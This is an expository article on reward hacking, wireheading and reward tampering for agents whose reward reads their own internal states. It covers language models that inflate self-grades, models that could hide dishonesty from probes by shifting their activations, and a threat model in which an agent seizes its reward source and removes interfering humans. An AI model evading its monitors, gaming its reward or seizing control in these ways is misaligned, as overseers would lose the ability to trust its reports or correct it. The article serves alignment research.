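# Incentive problems for agents whose reward depends on their own internal states

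## What it means for a reward to read the learner's own states

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learner) acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. Most scoring rules use only the agent's actions and their results. Some also use the agent's internal states, such as its confidence, its error in predicting the last observation, or the pattern of activity in its network while it writes a sentence. With this kind of rule, called an internal-state reward, the agent can sometimes earn more by changing the measured state without doing the work the designers wanted.

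*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook, describes an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its battery is either high or low. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects and a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. A policy is the rule by which it picks among these actions, such as "search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Learning means finding a policy with a high expected total reward over time.

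Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the same body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to whole organisms. The learner is one component of an animal or robot, and the "critic" that issues rewards is another component of the same nervous system. A reward may therefore depend on internal conditions without breaking the rule. For example, a robot's battery is inside the robot but outside the learner, which can recharge it only by driving to the charger. The rule becomes harder to satisfy when the reward depends on something the learner changes directly, such as its beliefs or the activity of its own network.

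### Beliefs, activations and probes

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to keep some summary of what it has seen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account, in which a predictive model turns the agent's history of observations and actions into forecasts of what it will observe next. The belief state is the summary used to make those forecasts. If the world may be in hidden state 1 or 2, and the agent is 90 percent confident of state 1, its belief state could be the pair (0.9, 0.1). It could also be the internal vector of a neural network, whose numbers have no labels.

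A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something, for example that a claim the network has just written is false. A probe is a small classifier that reads such a property from the activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe for factual errors in the language model Gemma-3-12B. They collected long answers on subjects such as biology and law, had a second model with web search mark the unsupported claims, and trained the probe to predict those marks from Gemma's activations. The probe outputs the probability that a claim is unsupported. They checked that these probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the claims that score 0.7 should turn out to be unsupported.

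A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it to generate text. Testing whether it does requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes too. It is easy to infer "the model believes" from "the probe fires", and much of the later argument depends on that inference.

### Three ways for the reward to rise

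An ordinary reward is a function R(x), where x is the agent's behavior and its effects. An internal-state reward is R(x, h), where h is the learner's internal state. In their survey of curiosity methods, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Latyshev and Panov (2023) make the same extension. They allow the reward to depend on the agent's internal representations and its learned model of the world, as well as on the state, the action and the next state.

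Take a language model that loses reward whenever a probe reads "I am being dishonest":

R(x, h) = T(x) − λ·p(h)

T(x) is the task score, such as users' rating of the answer, p(h) is the probability that the probe assigns to dishonesty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This setup is close to practice, since *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, trained language models against a lie detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering falsehood is rated 0.9, the honest answer is rated 0.6, and λ is 0.5. If the probe gives 0.8 for the falsehood and 0.1 for the honest answer, the falsehood's reward is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, slightly less than the honest answer's 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

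The reward can rise because the world changes as intended. The model stops telling the falsehood, and the probe reading falls because there is no dishonesty to detect.

The reward can also rise because the agent's inputs change. Suppose the model can look things up, and a file within its reach contradicts the flattering answer. A model that has learned never to open the file can give the same answer without the internal state that sets off the probe, and the user is just as misled. Everitt and colleagues describe a cruder version in a small grid world, where the reward counts the diamonds the agent sees in a goal area and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The extreme case is the "delusion box", a device that gives an agent complete control over what it observes.

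Finally, h can change while behavior stays the same. Suppose the model writes the identical falsehood, but its activations have shifted so that the probe now reads 0.1. The reward rises to 0.85, well above the most an honest answer can receive. Only a reward that depends on internal states can change this way, because R(x) cannot change unless x does.

Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can produce the same behavior from many different internal states. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves this while developing a method for shrinking such networks. Suppose a block of the network computes F(v) = W_out σ(W_in v), where v is a vector of activations, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is the nonlinear step between them. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, so QᵀQ = I). If W_in is replaced by W_in Qᵀ, W_out by Q W_out, and the input v by Qv, then Qᵀ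 and Q cancel before σ, which receives the same numbers as before, and the block returns Q F(v), the old result rotated. Making this change throughout the model, from the input embedding to the final output, rotates every vector passing between blocks but leaves the probability of each word unchanged. A linear probe that used to compute w·v now computes w·Qv, and a suitable Q can make that product large, zero or negative. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a network using LayerNorm, a common normalization step, must first be rewritten into an equivalent form, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector and so treats one direction differently from the rest.

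The theorem shows that h can move, but it gives no reason to expect that training will move it. A plain rotation would also hide nothing from a newly fitted probe, since a rotation can be undone. Belief states can likewise be encoded in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues point out that one predictive model may encode 90 percent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's predictive model switches from one code to the other, a reward computed from the vector favors the opposite behavior, even though the environment has not changed. Either tampering by the agent or ordinary further training could cause this switch.

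### Rewards of this kind in use

Internal-state rewards are common and older than language models. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 rewards computed from statistics of the learner's own learning. More recently, researchers with too few answer keys have rewarded language models for their confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a training method in which a model's own confidence is the only reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems.

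| Internal-state reward | What it reads | It pays more when | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (curiosity) | The gap between the forecast next state and the actual one | The forecast was wrong | Latyshev and Panov |
| Uncertainty in a belief | The spread among the forecasts of several world models | The models disagree | Latyshev and Panov |
| Confidence of a language model | The probabilities it gives to each possible next token (word or word fragment) | Probability gathers on a few tokens | *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*; Jin and colleagues |
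| Probe score | Activations, in a frozen copy of the model | The probe rates the correction of a false claim as sound | Prasad and colleagues |
| Bodily drive, such as hunger | A physiological deficit | The deficit shrinks | Barto |

The rows differ in how directly the learner can set the quantity that determines its reward. A hungry animal cannot raise its blood sugar just by thinking; it has to eat. Curiosity rewards give the learner more direct control than that, but not complete control. Linke and colleagues found that rewards for the amount of learning, such as the change in a predictor's weights, work well if each predictor slows its own learning when it can make no progress. A predictor with a fixed learning rate that is trying to predict pure noise never stops changing its weights, so it keeps generating reward while learning nothing.

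Confidence is an extreme case, since the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence in it. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with confidence rewards, one of which, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Accuracy on a coding benchmark rose early, peaking at 16.6 percent after 30 steps under one of the rewards. By step 100, average self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, depending on the reward, while answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Under the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3 percent by step 200. A comparison model rewarded for passing tests had reached 15.4 percent at step 100. The answers changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate a change in h, but it does show a measure of the learner's state ceasing to track the quality it stood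 for.

In the probe-score row, the reward probe from Prasad and colleagues' pipeline reads a frozen copy of the network, an earlier version that no longer trains. The copy's activations depend only on the text it receives, so the reward is in effect an R(x) again. The learner can raise the reward by writing different text, but changing its own activations has no effect unless the text changes too.

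### Wireheading and its neighbors

"Wireheading", the standard name for short-circuiting a reward, goes back to an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would work for a weak current delivered to certain parts of the brain. They discovered this partly by luck. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's recollection that an electrode had missed its target and that the animal kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the shock. Given a lever, one rat stimulated itself about once every five seconds. Another, after 24 hours without food, stopped at the point in a maze where the current came on and never went on to the food. In Olds's account the rats dozed off soon after he cut the current, though later retellings say they forgot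 to sleep. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven introduced the word "wirehead" in 1969 for people addicted to a wire in the brain, and writers on artificial intelligence adopted it.

Wireheading now means raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is produced, instead of doing the task. Reward tampering is improper influence by the agent on its reward function or on that function's inputs. The two overlap heavily, but an agent that stops its designers from correcting a faulty reward function is tampering even if the signal does not rise. Ordinary reward hacking exploits a badly chosen target without interfering with how the reward is produced. The model in the running example might do this by misleading users with carefully selected true statements, which earn high ratings and which the probe was never built to detect. Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Africa and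 Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, count wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, while Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude merely exploiting a flawed reward function.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own program, weights or ways of forming beliefs. It need not involve reward. For example, an agent might rewrite its planning code to run faster. Self-modification is easy to distinguish from tampering when the reward is R(x), but harder when it is R(x, h), because an agent that changes its own h also changes an input to the reward function. Learning itself consists of changes to h, so whether a change counts as tampering depends on whether it was proper.

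### Two senses of "incentive"

The claim that an agent "has an incentive" to alter its internal states has two possible meanings, and arguments on this subject often go wrong by switching between them.

One sense of "incentive" concerns planning. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They draw the situation as a diagram of causes and effects. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions through a variable to the reward, the agent has no such incentive to influence that variable. If there is a chain, the agent may have the incentive but does not necessarily have it. An incentive in this sense depends on the best available choice, and it matters in practice for agents capable enough to find that choice.

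The other sense concerns training. Barto traces the word "reinforcement" to the psychology of animal learning, where it means that an event following a response makes the response more likely to recur. A training process strengthens whatever preceded the reward, whether or not anything in the agent represented the reward or planned to obtain it. The update formula determines how far this strengthening extends to the activations themselves.

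Africa and Ting supply an instance of each. Their lemma is about the best choice. Suppose that one action always yields the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. With γ as the discount on later rewards, manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then choosing as well as possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so the optimal policy always manipulates. Their experiment is about training. They let two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters grade their own answers and paid them the grade as reward. On summarization, one model's reward went to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy sat near 0.05, against about 0.20 for a model paid by an outside score. The other model, on arithmetic, inflated its grades and still got about 75 percent of the answers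 right. The lemma does not forbid this, since a top grade costs nothing in accuracy, but it gives no way to predict it either. (A written grade is part of the output, so the experiment bears on control over a reward and only indirectly on activations.)

Either sense can apply without the other. A planner may recognize that it could fool the probe even though training never pushed it toward doing so. In the running example, training might also shift the activations to where the probe can't detect them, even if the model has no plan about the probe.

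There are four main views on when an internal-state reward goes wrong. The first is that such a reward always corrupts what it reads, because the pressure to score well falls on the reading itself. The second is that rewarding beliefs offers protection, because an agent that scores outcomes by what it believes about the world gains nothing from observations it knows are fake. The third is that safety depends on how the agent plans, and that the agent is safe only if it judges every future by its current standards, including futures in which its beliefs have changed. The fourth is that the result depends on which changes the training algorithm reinforces. These views differ on whether an agent can gain by steering its own beliefs, whether training against an internal reading changes the behavior or only the representation, and whether a check that was not used in training still works afterwards.

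## The view that such a reward corrupts what it reads

People who think that internal-state rewards always go wrong expect a capable optimizer to improve the reading in whichever way is easiest, whether or not what the reading measures improves. Some argue this by working out what an ideal planning agent would choose, and others by asking what an update rule strengthens during training.

### The delusion box

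In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an idealized agent would do with a delusion box, which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. As part of each action, the agent writes a short program for the box that can replace any observation with any other. Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

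| Agent | What it maximizes | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, in as few steps as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much of the prior probability its history has ruled out | Not consistently |

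For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ its average reward from honest work. If the box exists, the agent can use it to set its reward to the maximum of 1, so using the box is worth at least P. Honest work earns r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there is none, so it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever

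P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work gets an average reward r̄ of 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The threshold rises to about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9, but the agent is safe at every P only if r̄ is 1. The bound also favors honest work, because it assumes honest work gets a perfect score in every world without a box. If honest work instead gets 0.7 in every world and a futile attempt to use the box gets 0, the agent switches at P = 0.7. If a futile attempt doesn't reduce the reward, any probability above zero is enough to make the agent switch. Africa and Ting's lemma about manipulated measurements covers the case where the agent is certain that manipulation works.

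Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P high enough for the arguments to hold. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, but he proposes changing what the agent maximizes, by computing utility from a learned model of the world.

The goal-seeking agent can switch much sooner, because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. Suppose the box needs 3 steps to display the observations that count as success, while achieving the goal honestly takes 10. The box is then worth at least P/2³ and honest work at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128, less than 1 percent.

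The other two agents matter more here, because their utility depends on their own beliefs. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so identifying an environment with prior probability ρ takes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the environments containing a box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, while the true environment, a complicated world that contains a box, has a prior probability of one in a million. The prediction-seeking agent needs about 3 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but about 20 to learn how the world works. It therefore stops learning after about 3 mistakes, programs the box to show only zeros, and predicts them correctly from then on.

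The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior probability of all the environments that fit its history h, so it gains by ruling environments out. Since it wrote the box's program, it can learn from the box's output only that a box exists, and ρ(h) stops falling at 1/8. Observations of the outside world can lower ρ(h) toward one in a million. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

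Two agents with access to the delusion box earn utility from their beliefs, but only one blinds itself, so the example does not show that a reward for beliefs always corrupts them. However, the knowledge-seeking agent behaves well only if it cannot edit ρ. If it could, it could assign its own history a probability near zero and collect almost the full utility without learning anything. A later theorem gives a similar result for "hedonistic" agents, which judge each future by the utility function they would have by then and so gain by adopting one that is always satisfied.

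Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that is using the box collects the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. In the simplified case they worked through, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about threats to its code, but every look at the real world risks a wrong prediction.

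### Avoiding surprise and seeking it

Neuroscientists have argued about an agent similar to the prediction-seeking one. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. An observation s has surprise −log p(s|m), where m is the organism's model of the world, so improbable observations are surprising. Critics asked why such a creature would not find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

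Friston's reply distinguishes how varied the sensory input is, H(S), from how surprising it is on average to a creature with model m, H(S|m). A dark room brings H(S) close to zero but makes H(S|m) high for most creatures. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment. Each dark moment then carries 6.6 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.01), compared with about 0.01 bits for each light one, so the creature leaves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) therefore dismisses the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

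The reply holds only if the model stays the same. If the creature sits in the dark until its model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise drops to 0.01 bits even though the creature has not moved. Friston lists changing the model as a way to reduce surprise, alongside acting on the world and revising one's predictions. In his account, evolution limits this, because a lineage that came to expect darkness would survive only if it could live in the dark, as some cave animals do.

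Thornton illustrates what happens without that limit. He imagines several camera robots at a football match, all built to minimize surprise but each free to choose how it assigns probabilities. A pink elephant appears on the pitch. One robot expects images made of blobs, finds nothing surprising, and does nothing. Another expects checkered textures and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third models the world roughly as people do, recognizes that the elephant is very improbable, and flees. Clark answers that selection would remove robots with useless ways of measuring surprise, and Friston adds that a designer could do the selecting. This answer is reasonable for animals, but for an artificial learner it means that something other than the learner's own reward has to constrain the model.

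Rewarding surprise leads to a different trap, called the noisy-television problem. An agent that earns reward for its prediction errors comes across a television showing random static. It can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward and never leaves. Linke and colleagues, who credit the problem to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, built a simple version of it to test intrinsic rewards.

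In the first experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among four signals, each with its own predictor. Two signals were random noise around a fixed mean, one was constant, and one drifted slowly. The agent was supposed to learn the constant and the two means, then spend most of its time on the drifting signal, the only one with anything left to learn. Each predictor stored one number, w, and moved it toward each new value by a fraction α of the error δ. The weight-change reward is therefore α|δ|. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation shifts the learner's whole probability distribution over the quantity it is estimating. For a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width σ, it reduces to (change in w)²/2σ², so it increases with the size of the weight change.

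With a fixed α, both rewards led the agent to favor the noise. If α is 0.1, a noisy signal in this experiment gives a weight-change reward of about 0.08 per step forever, while the drifting signal, sampled at every step, gives about 0.06. The agent could not rewrite the predictors, but choosing their inputs was enough to get rewards that did not reflect learning.

Linke and colleagues then replaced the fixed α with one that each predictor adjusted for itself, and called these predictors "introspective". Each α shrinks when successive errors keep changing sign, because the predictor is fitting noise, and grows when they keep the same sign, because there is something to learn. The noisy signals soon yielded little reward, and the agent moved to the drifting signal under both rewards. Prediction error fell to about half its earlier level across the rewards tested. The reward for weight change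 did best, with an error of 0.108, and a reward for the raw squared error, which takes no account of α, did worst, at 0.292.

The repair did not work for every reward in a harder test with eight signals, one of which occasionally jumped by a large amount. The agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise ended up choosing the jumping signal almost every time, and its predictions were worse than if it had chosen at random. Linke and colleagues attribute this to their approximation of Bayesian surprise, which wrongly assumed that the data followed a bell curve. Rewarding weight change again worked best. Some other rewards led to sensible choices only when the predictors learned slowly, which made their predictions poor.

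These results are evidence against the claim that such a reward always corrupts what it reads. They are also consistent with the more careful version of the view, because the repair worked only while the agent couldn't control α. An agent whose reward is α|δ| and who could set α would have an incentive to keep it high.

### Taking control of the reward's source

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, takes the planning argument made about an imaginary box and applies it to the physical equipment that delivers rewards. Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and describes where each might fail.

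Suppose an agent plays chess on a computer and receives a reward for each win. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen: reward comes from winning, or reward comes from the memory cell where the computer records wins. Their predictions differ only if something changes the cell without a win.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the memory cell.
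2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, so it will test the hypothesis if the answer is worth more than the test. Cohen allows that an agent trained to stay close to human behavior might not do so.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the memory-cell hypothesis. This could fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth and a computer. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for most agents that do useful work in the real world.
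4. The test is cheap, whichever hypothesis is true. For an agent that cares only about the near future, even a short test uses up much of the reward it could earn. For an agent that has stopped learning, a test is impossible.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. Some way to take control of the cell therefore probably exists. Cohen has proposed breaking this assumption by sealing the agent and a human operator in together for the length of each task.
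6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win, so people who try to take back control of the cell will lose. Cohen treats this as close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced".

An agent that confirms the memory-cell hypothesis and plans far ahead has reason to hold the cell at its maximum and to remove anything that might interfere, including people. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In his essay, Cohen deliberately uses probabilities that lean optimistic and puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 percent. Of those 61 points, 48 come from the chance that governments or other groups prevent the deployment of such agents, and only 10 from the chance that the assumptions reliably fail. These are personal estimates, and the argument does not depend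 on them.

Critics, including the researcher Alex Turner, have mainly disputed the claim that training an agent with reward makes it seek reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the early plays what produces reward and then do more of it, which amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. This shows that some tasks require the strategy, but not that the agent would use it everywhere. Cohen argues that it would, because an agent that has found the strategy effective in new games would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

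The argument carries over to internal readings, but not automatically. Cohen holds that richer feedback changes little, because an agent that must learn how its environment works will always consider the hypothesis that its goal is to control the feedback. A reward computed from a probe raises the same two hypotheses, that honest answers are rewarded and that low probe readings are rewarded. The agent might need only a few answers to test them. But the fifth assumption is harder to grant here, since the agent would have to deliberately change its activations in the right direction without changing its answer. We have little reason to think it can do this just because it can take over a memory cell.

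### Optimizing against a detector

A network can also come to defeat a probe without planning to. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Training that penalizes a network whenever a detector finds an unaligned thought, such as a plan to deceive, favors networks with fewer such thoughts, but also networks whose unaligned thoughts are harder to detect. Yudkowsky concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," a line Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

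In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule, which Byrnes also quotes. Under this rule, developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method it used to reach that output or on the technique they use to examine the method. Mowshowitz calls breaking the rule "the Most Forbidden Technique". People use the examination technique to detect misbehavior, so the rule keeps it out of training to ensure that its results stay reliable.

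The argument applies only if the detector misses some bad thoughts. Byrnes makes an exception for interpretability tools thorough enough to catch them all, but considers such tools a long shot. Yudkowsky also does not call any of the problems listed in *AGI Ruin* impossible to solve. He argues that researchers will not have a hundred years and unlimited retries to solve them.

Even if the detector is imperfect, the argument depends on two premises. The first is that training favors a low reading whether the network has become honest or only harder to read, which follows directly from the reward formula. The second is that training will reach hidden dishonesty before it settles on honesty. The detector fails in practice only if this happens, and the reward formula alone does not determine whether it will.

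The flattering model from the running example shows the difference. Its reward is 0.50 for a falsehood that the probe detects, 0.55 for an honest answer, and 0.85 for a falsehood hidden from the probe. Suppose that at the start of training the model produces the detectable falsehood 70 percent of the time, the honest answer just under 30 percent of the time, and the hidden falsehood once in 10,000 answers. The average reward is then about 0.515. Linke and colleagues trained their agent with a standard rule, the gradient bandit. Under this rule, the expected push toward an option is proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This product is about 0.30 × 0.035, or 0.0105, for the honest answer and 0.0001 × 0.335, or 0.00003, for the hidden falsehood. The push toward the honest answer is therefore about 300 times as strong, even though its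 reward is lower.

The hidden falsehood still earns the highest reward, so with unlimited training it would eventually dominate, but real training runs end. If its probability stayed at one in 10,000, there would be a 90 percent chance that it never appeared in the first 1,000 answers, and training cannot reinforce an answer the model never gives. The selection premise holds throughout this example, yet the model becomes more honest as long as the hidden falsehood stays rare.

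Byrnes makes a similar distinction. He accepts the rule for ordinary language models, but thinks a system could escape the most direct form of the problem if the reward never directly changed the part that holds its beliefs. Such a reward would not create a plan for undetectable deception where none existed, but if the plan came up by chance, training would make it more common. Byrnes adds that a plan that only partly avoided detection might also earn some reward, and training could then improve it step by step. This is a serious possibility in the running example, where a falsehood that lowers the probe's reading from 0.8 to 0.6 already earns 0.60, more than the honest answer, and one that lowers it to 0.4 earns 0.70. If the model sometimes produces such partly hidden falsehoods, training can reach the fully hidden one through small improvements.

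## The view that rewarding beliefs prevents self-deception

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents used the delusion box, and for each of them a faked observation was worth as much as a real one. Hibbard proposed to change this by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He is content because he cares about their happiness. He is evaluating his belief about the dogs, and he has reason to avoid any delusion that would make that belief inaccurate. Hibbard argues that an agent built this way would have the same reason to keep its beliefs accurate.

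### From history to model to score

In the first of the calculation's two steps, the agent picks the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. This is the candidate with the highest value of P(h | q)·ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce this history and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favors short models.

A model has hidden states, such as where the dogs are, and the history rarely settles them completely. In the second step, the agent therefore scores every possible sequence z of hidden states and averages the scores:

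u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z)

P(z | h, q) is the probability of the sequence given the history, and u_q(h, z) is its utility. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility is 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a 90 percent probability that Smith is healthy, the utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Suppose the agent tapes a photograph of a healthy man over its camera. The history includes the taping, so the model treats the photograph as no evidence about Smith, and the utility does not rise. This works only because the calculation includes the agent's actions, since an agent that ignored them could not account for having blinded itself.

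### A world with three hidden variables

Hibbard works through the idea in a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, except that with probability 0.01 the result flips. Without flips, the world usually repeats every seven steps (it can also sit with all three variables at 0 until a flip restarts the cycle):

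| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (not visible) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces its readings of s and v with values it chooses. At every step it also names a value, and it earns 1 if that value equals r and 0 otherwise. Nothing the agent does affects s, r or v.

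The designers cannot write "r" into the utility function, because the agent has not yet learned a model that contains r. Instead, they describe it as the variable that the observations do not show. The agent then spends a training period learning how the world works. It can tell that its observations leave something out, because the readings s = 1, v = 0 lead to 0, 0 at one point in the cycle and to 1, 1 at another. If it turns the box on for a few steps and then off, the pattern usually resumes as if the box had stayed off, so something must have continued the cycle behind the false readings. Hibbard ran a computer search through 1,458 candidates for the shortest possible set of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. Once the agent has learned them, the description matches r and the agent starts to maximize its real utility function.

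An agent whose utility came from its observations would use the box here. If it earned 1 whenever its reading of s was 1, it would succeed on four of every seven steps by watching honestly and on every step by faking the reading. Hibbard's agent gains nothing from a fake reading, because r stays the same whatever the reading shows. For this agent, the averaging formula reduces to

u(h) = P(r = 1 | h) if it names 1, and P(r = 0 | h) if it names 0.

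The agent names the more likely value of r, so its expected utility equals the probability that its guess is right. That probability is 0.5 if the agent knows nothing about r and 1 if it is certain.

While the agent watches, it is certain of r, because r is the value of s that it saw one step earlier, so the accuracy of 0.99 given in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) is slightly too low. If the agent turns the box on and leaves it on, it can still calculate the cycle forward from the last values it saw, but it can't see the flips. The probability that no flip has occurred after n steps with the box on is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.61 for 50 steps.

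The guess about r does somewhat better than that, because not every flip spoils it. The rules carry a flip forward so that it reverses the true value on four of every seven later steps, and two reversals cancel. If m is the number of blind steps at which a flip would reverse the current value, the guess is right whenever an even number of those m flips occurred. The probability of this is (1 + 0.98ᵐ)/2, which gives the last column here:

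| Blind steps | Probability of no flip | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The agent can predict this decline from its model before it touches the switch, so it doesn't tamper with its observations. It would lose 0.01 from even a single blind step and gain nothing from the box.

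In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step, the agent predicts the next value and earns 1 if it is right. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it blinds itself, the average falls to 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the box because it only had to predict its own observations, whereas Hibbard's agent has to predict the variable behind them, which the box cannot change.

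### How far the examples carry

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. His general reason is that the agent can raise the average in the formula only by sharpening its probabilities, which requires it to keep observing. Rigorous work on a general class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents seems to have begun only with *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists his proposal among the earlier suggestions.

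This reason applies only if the agent can use the information. In both examples the agent places a bet, and a better-informed bet wins more often. If the utility were 1 whenever r = 1, with no bet, watching would not raise the expected utility, because no decision would depend on what the agent saw. The agent in these examples also cannot change the variables it cares about, although most useful tasks consist of changing such variables.

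The agent's confidence must also come from evidence. The formula would give full utility to an agent that could write "P(r = 1) = 1" into its own memory and then name 1. Hibbard's agent cannot do this, because its definition fixes how it calculates probabilities from its history, and it chooses only its actions. The language models that Jin and colleagues rewarded for confidence had no such separation between calculating probabilities and choosing actions.

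Hibbard himself points out another limit, which is that an agent in a deterministic world no longer needs to observe anything once it has learned an accurate model. If the flip probability in the three-variable world were zero, the blind agent's guess would stay correct forever, so it would have no reason either to turn on the box or to avoid it. In his 2015 book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic. That is only a partial answer, because the strength of the incentive to keep observing depends on how unpredictable the relevant variable is. One blind step lowers expected utility by exactly the flip probability. If that were one in a million, and the utility function also gave slight credit for saving power, an agent might well switch off its sensors for long stretches to save power.

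Accurate beliefs also do not prevent an agent from tampering with things outside itself. The book considers an agent whose utility depends on how people in its model rate their lives. Such an agent could operate on people's brains to make them give high ratings, and it would be right to believe that the ratings had gone up. Hibbard proposes having the people in the model, as they are now, rate the possible futures, so that the agent gains nothing by changing what people will value later.

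### Utility functions that endorse delusion

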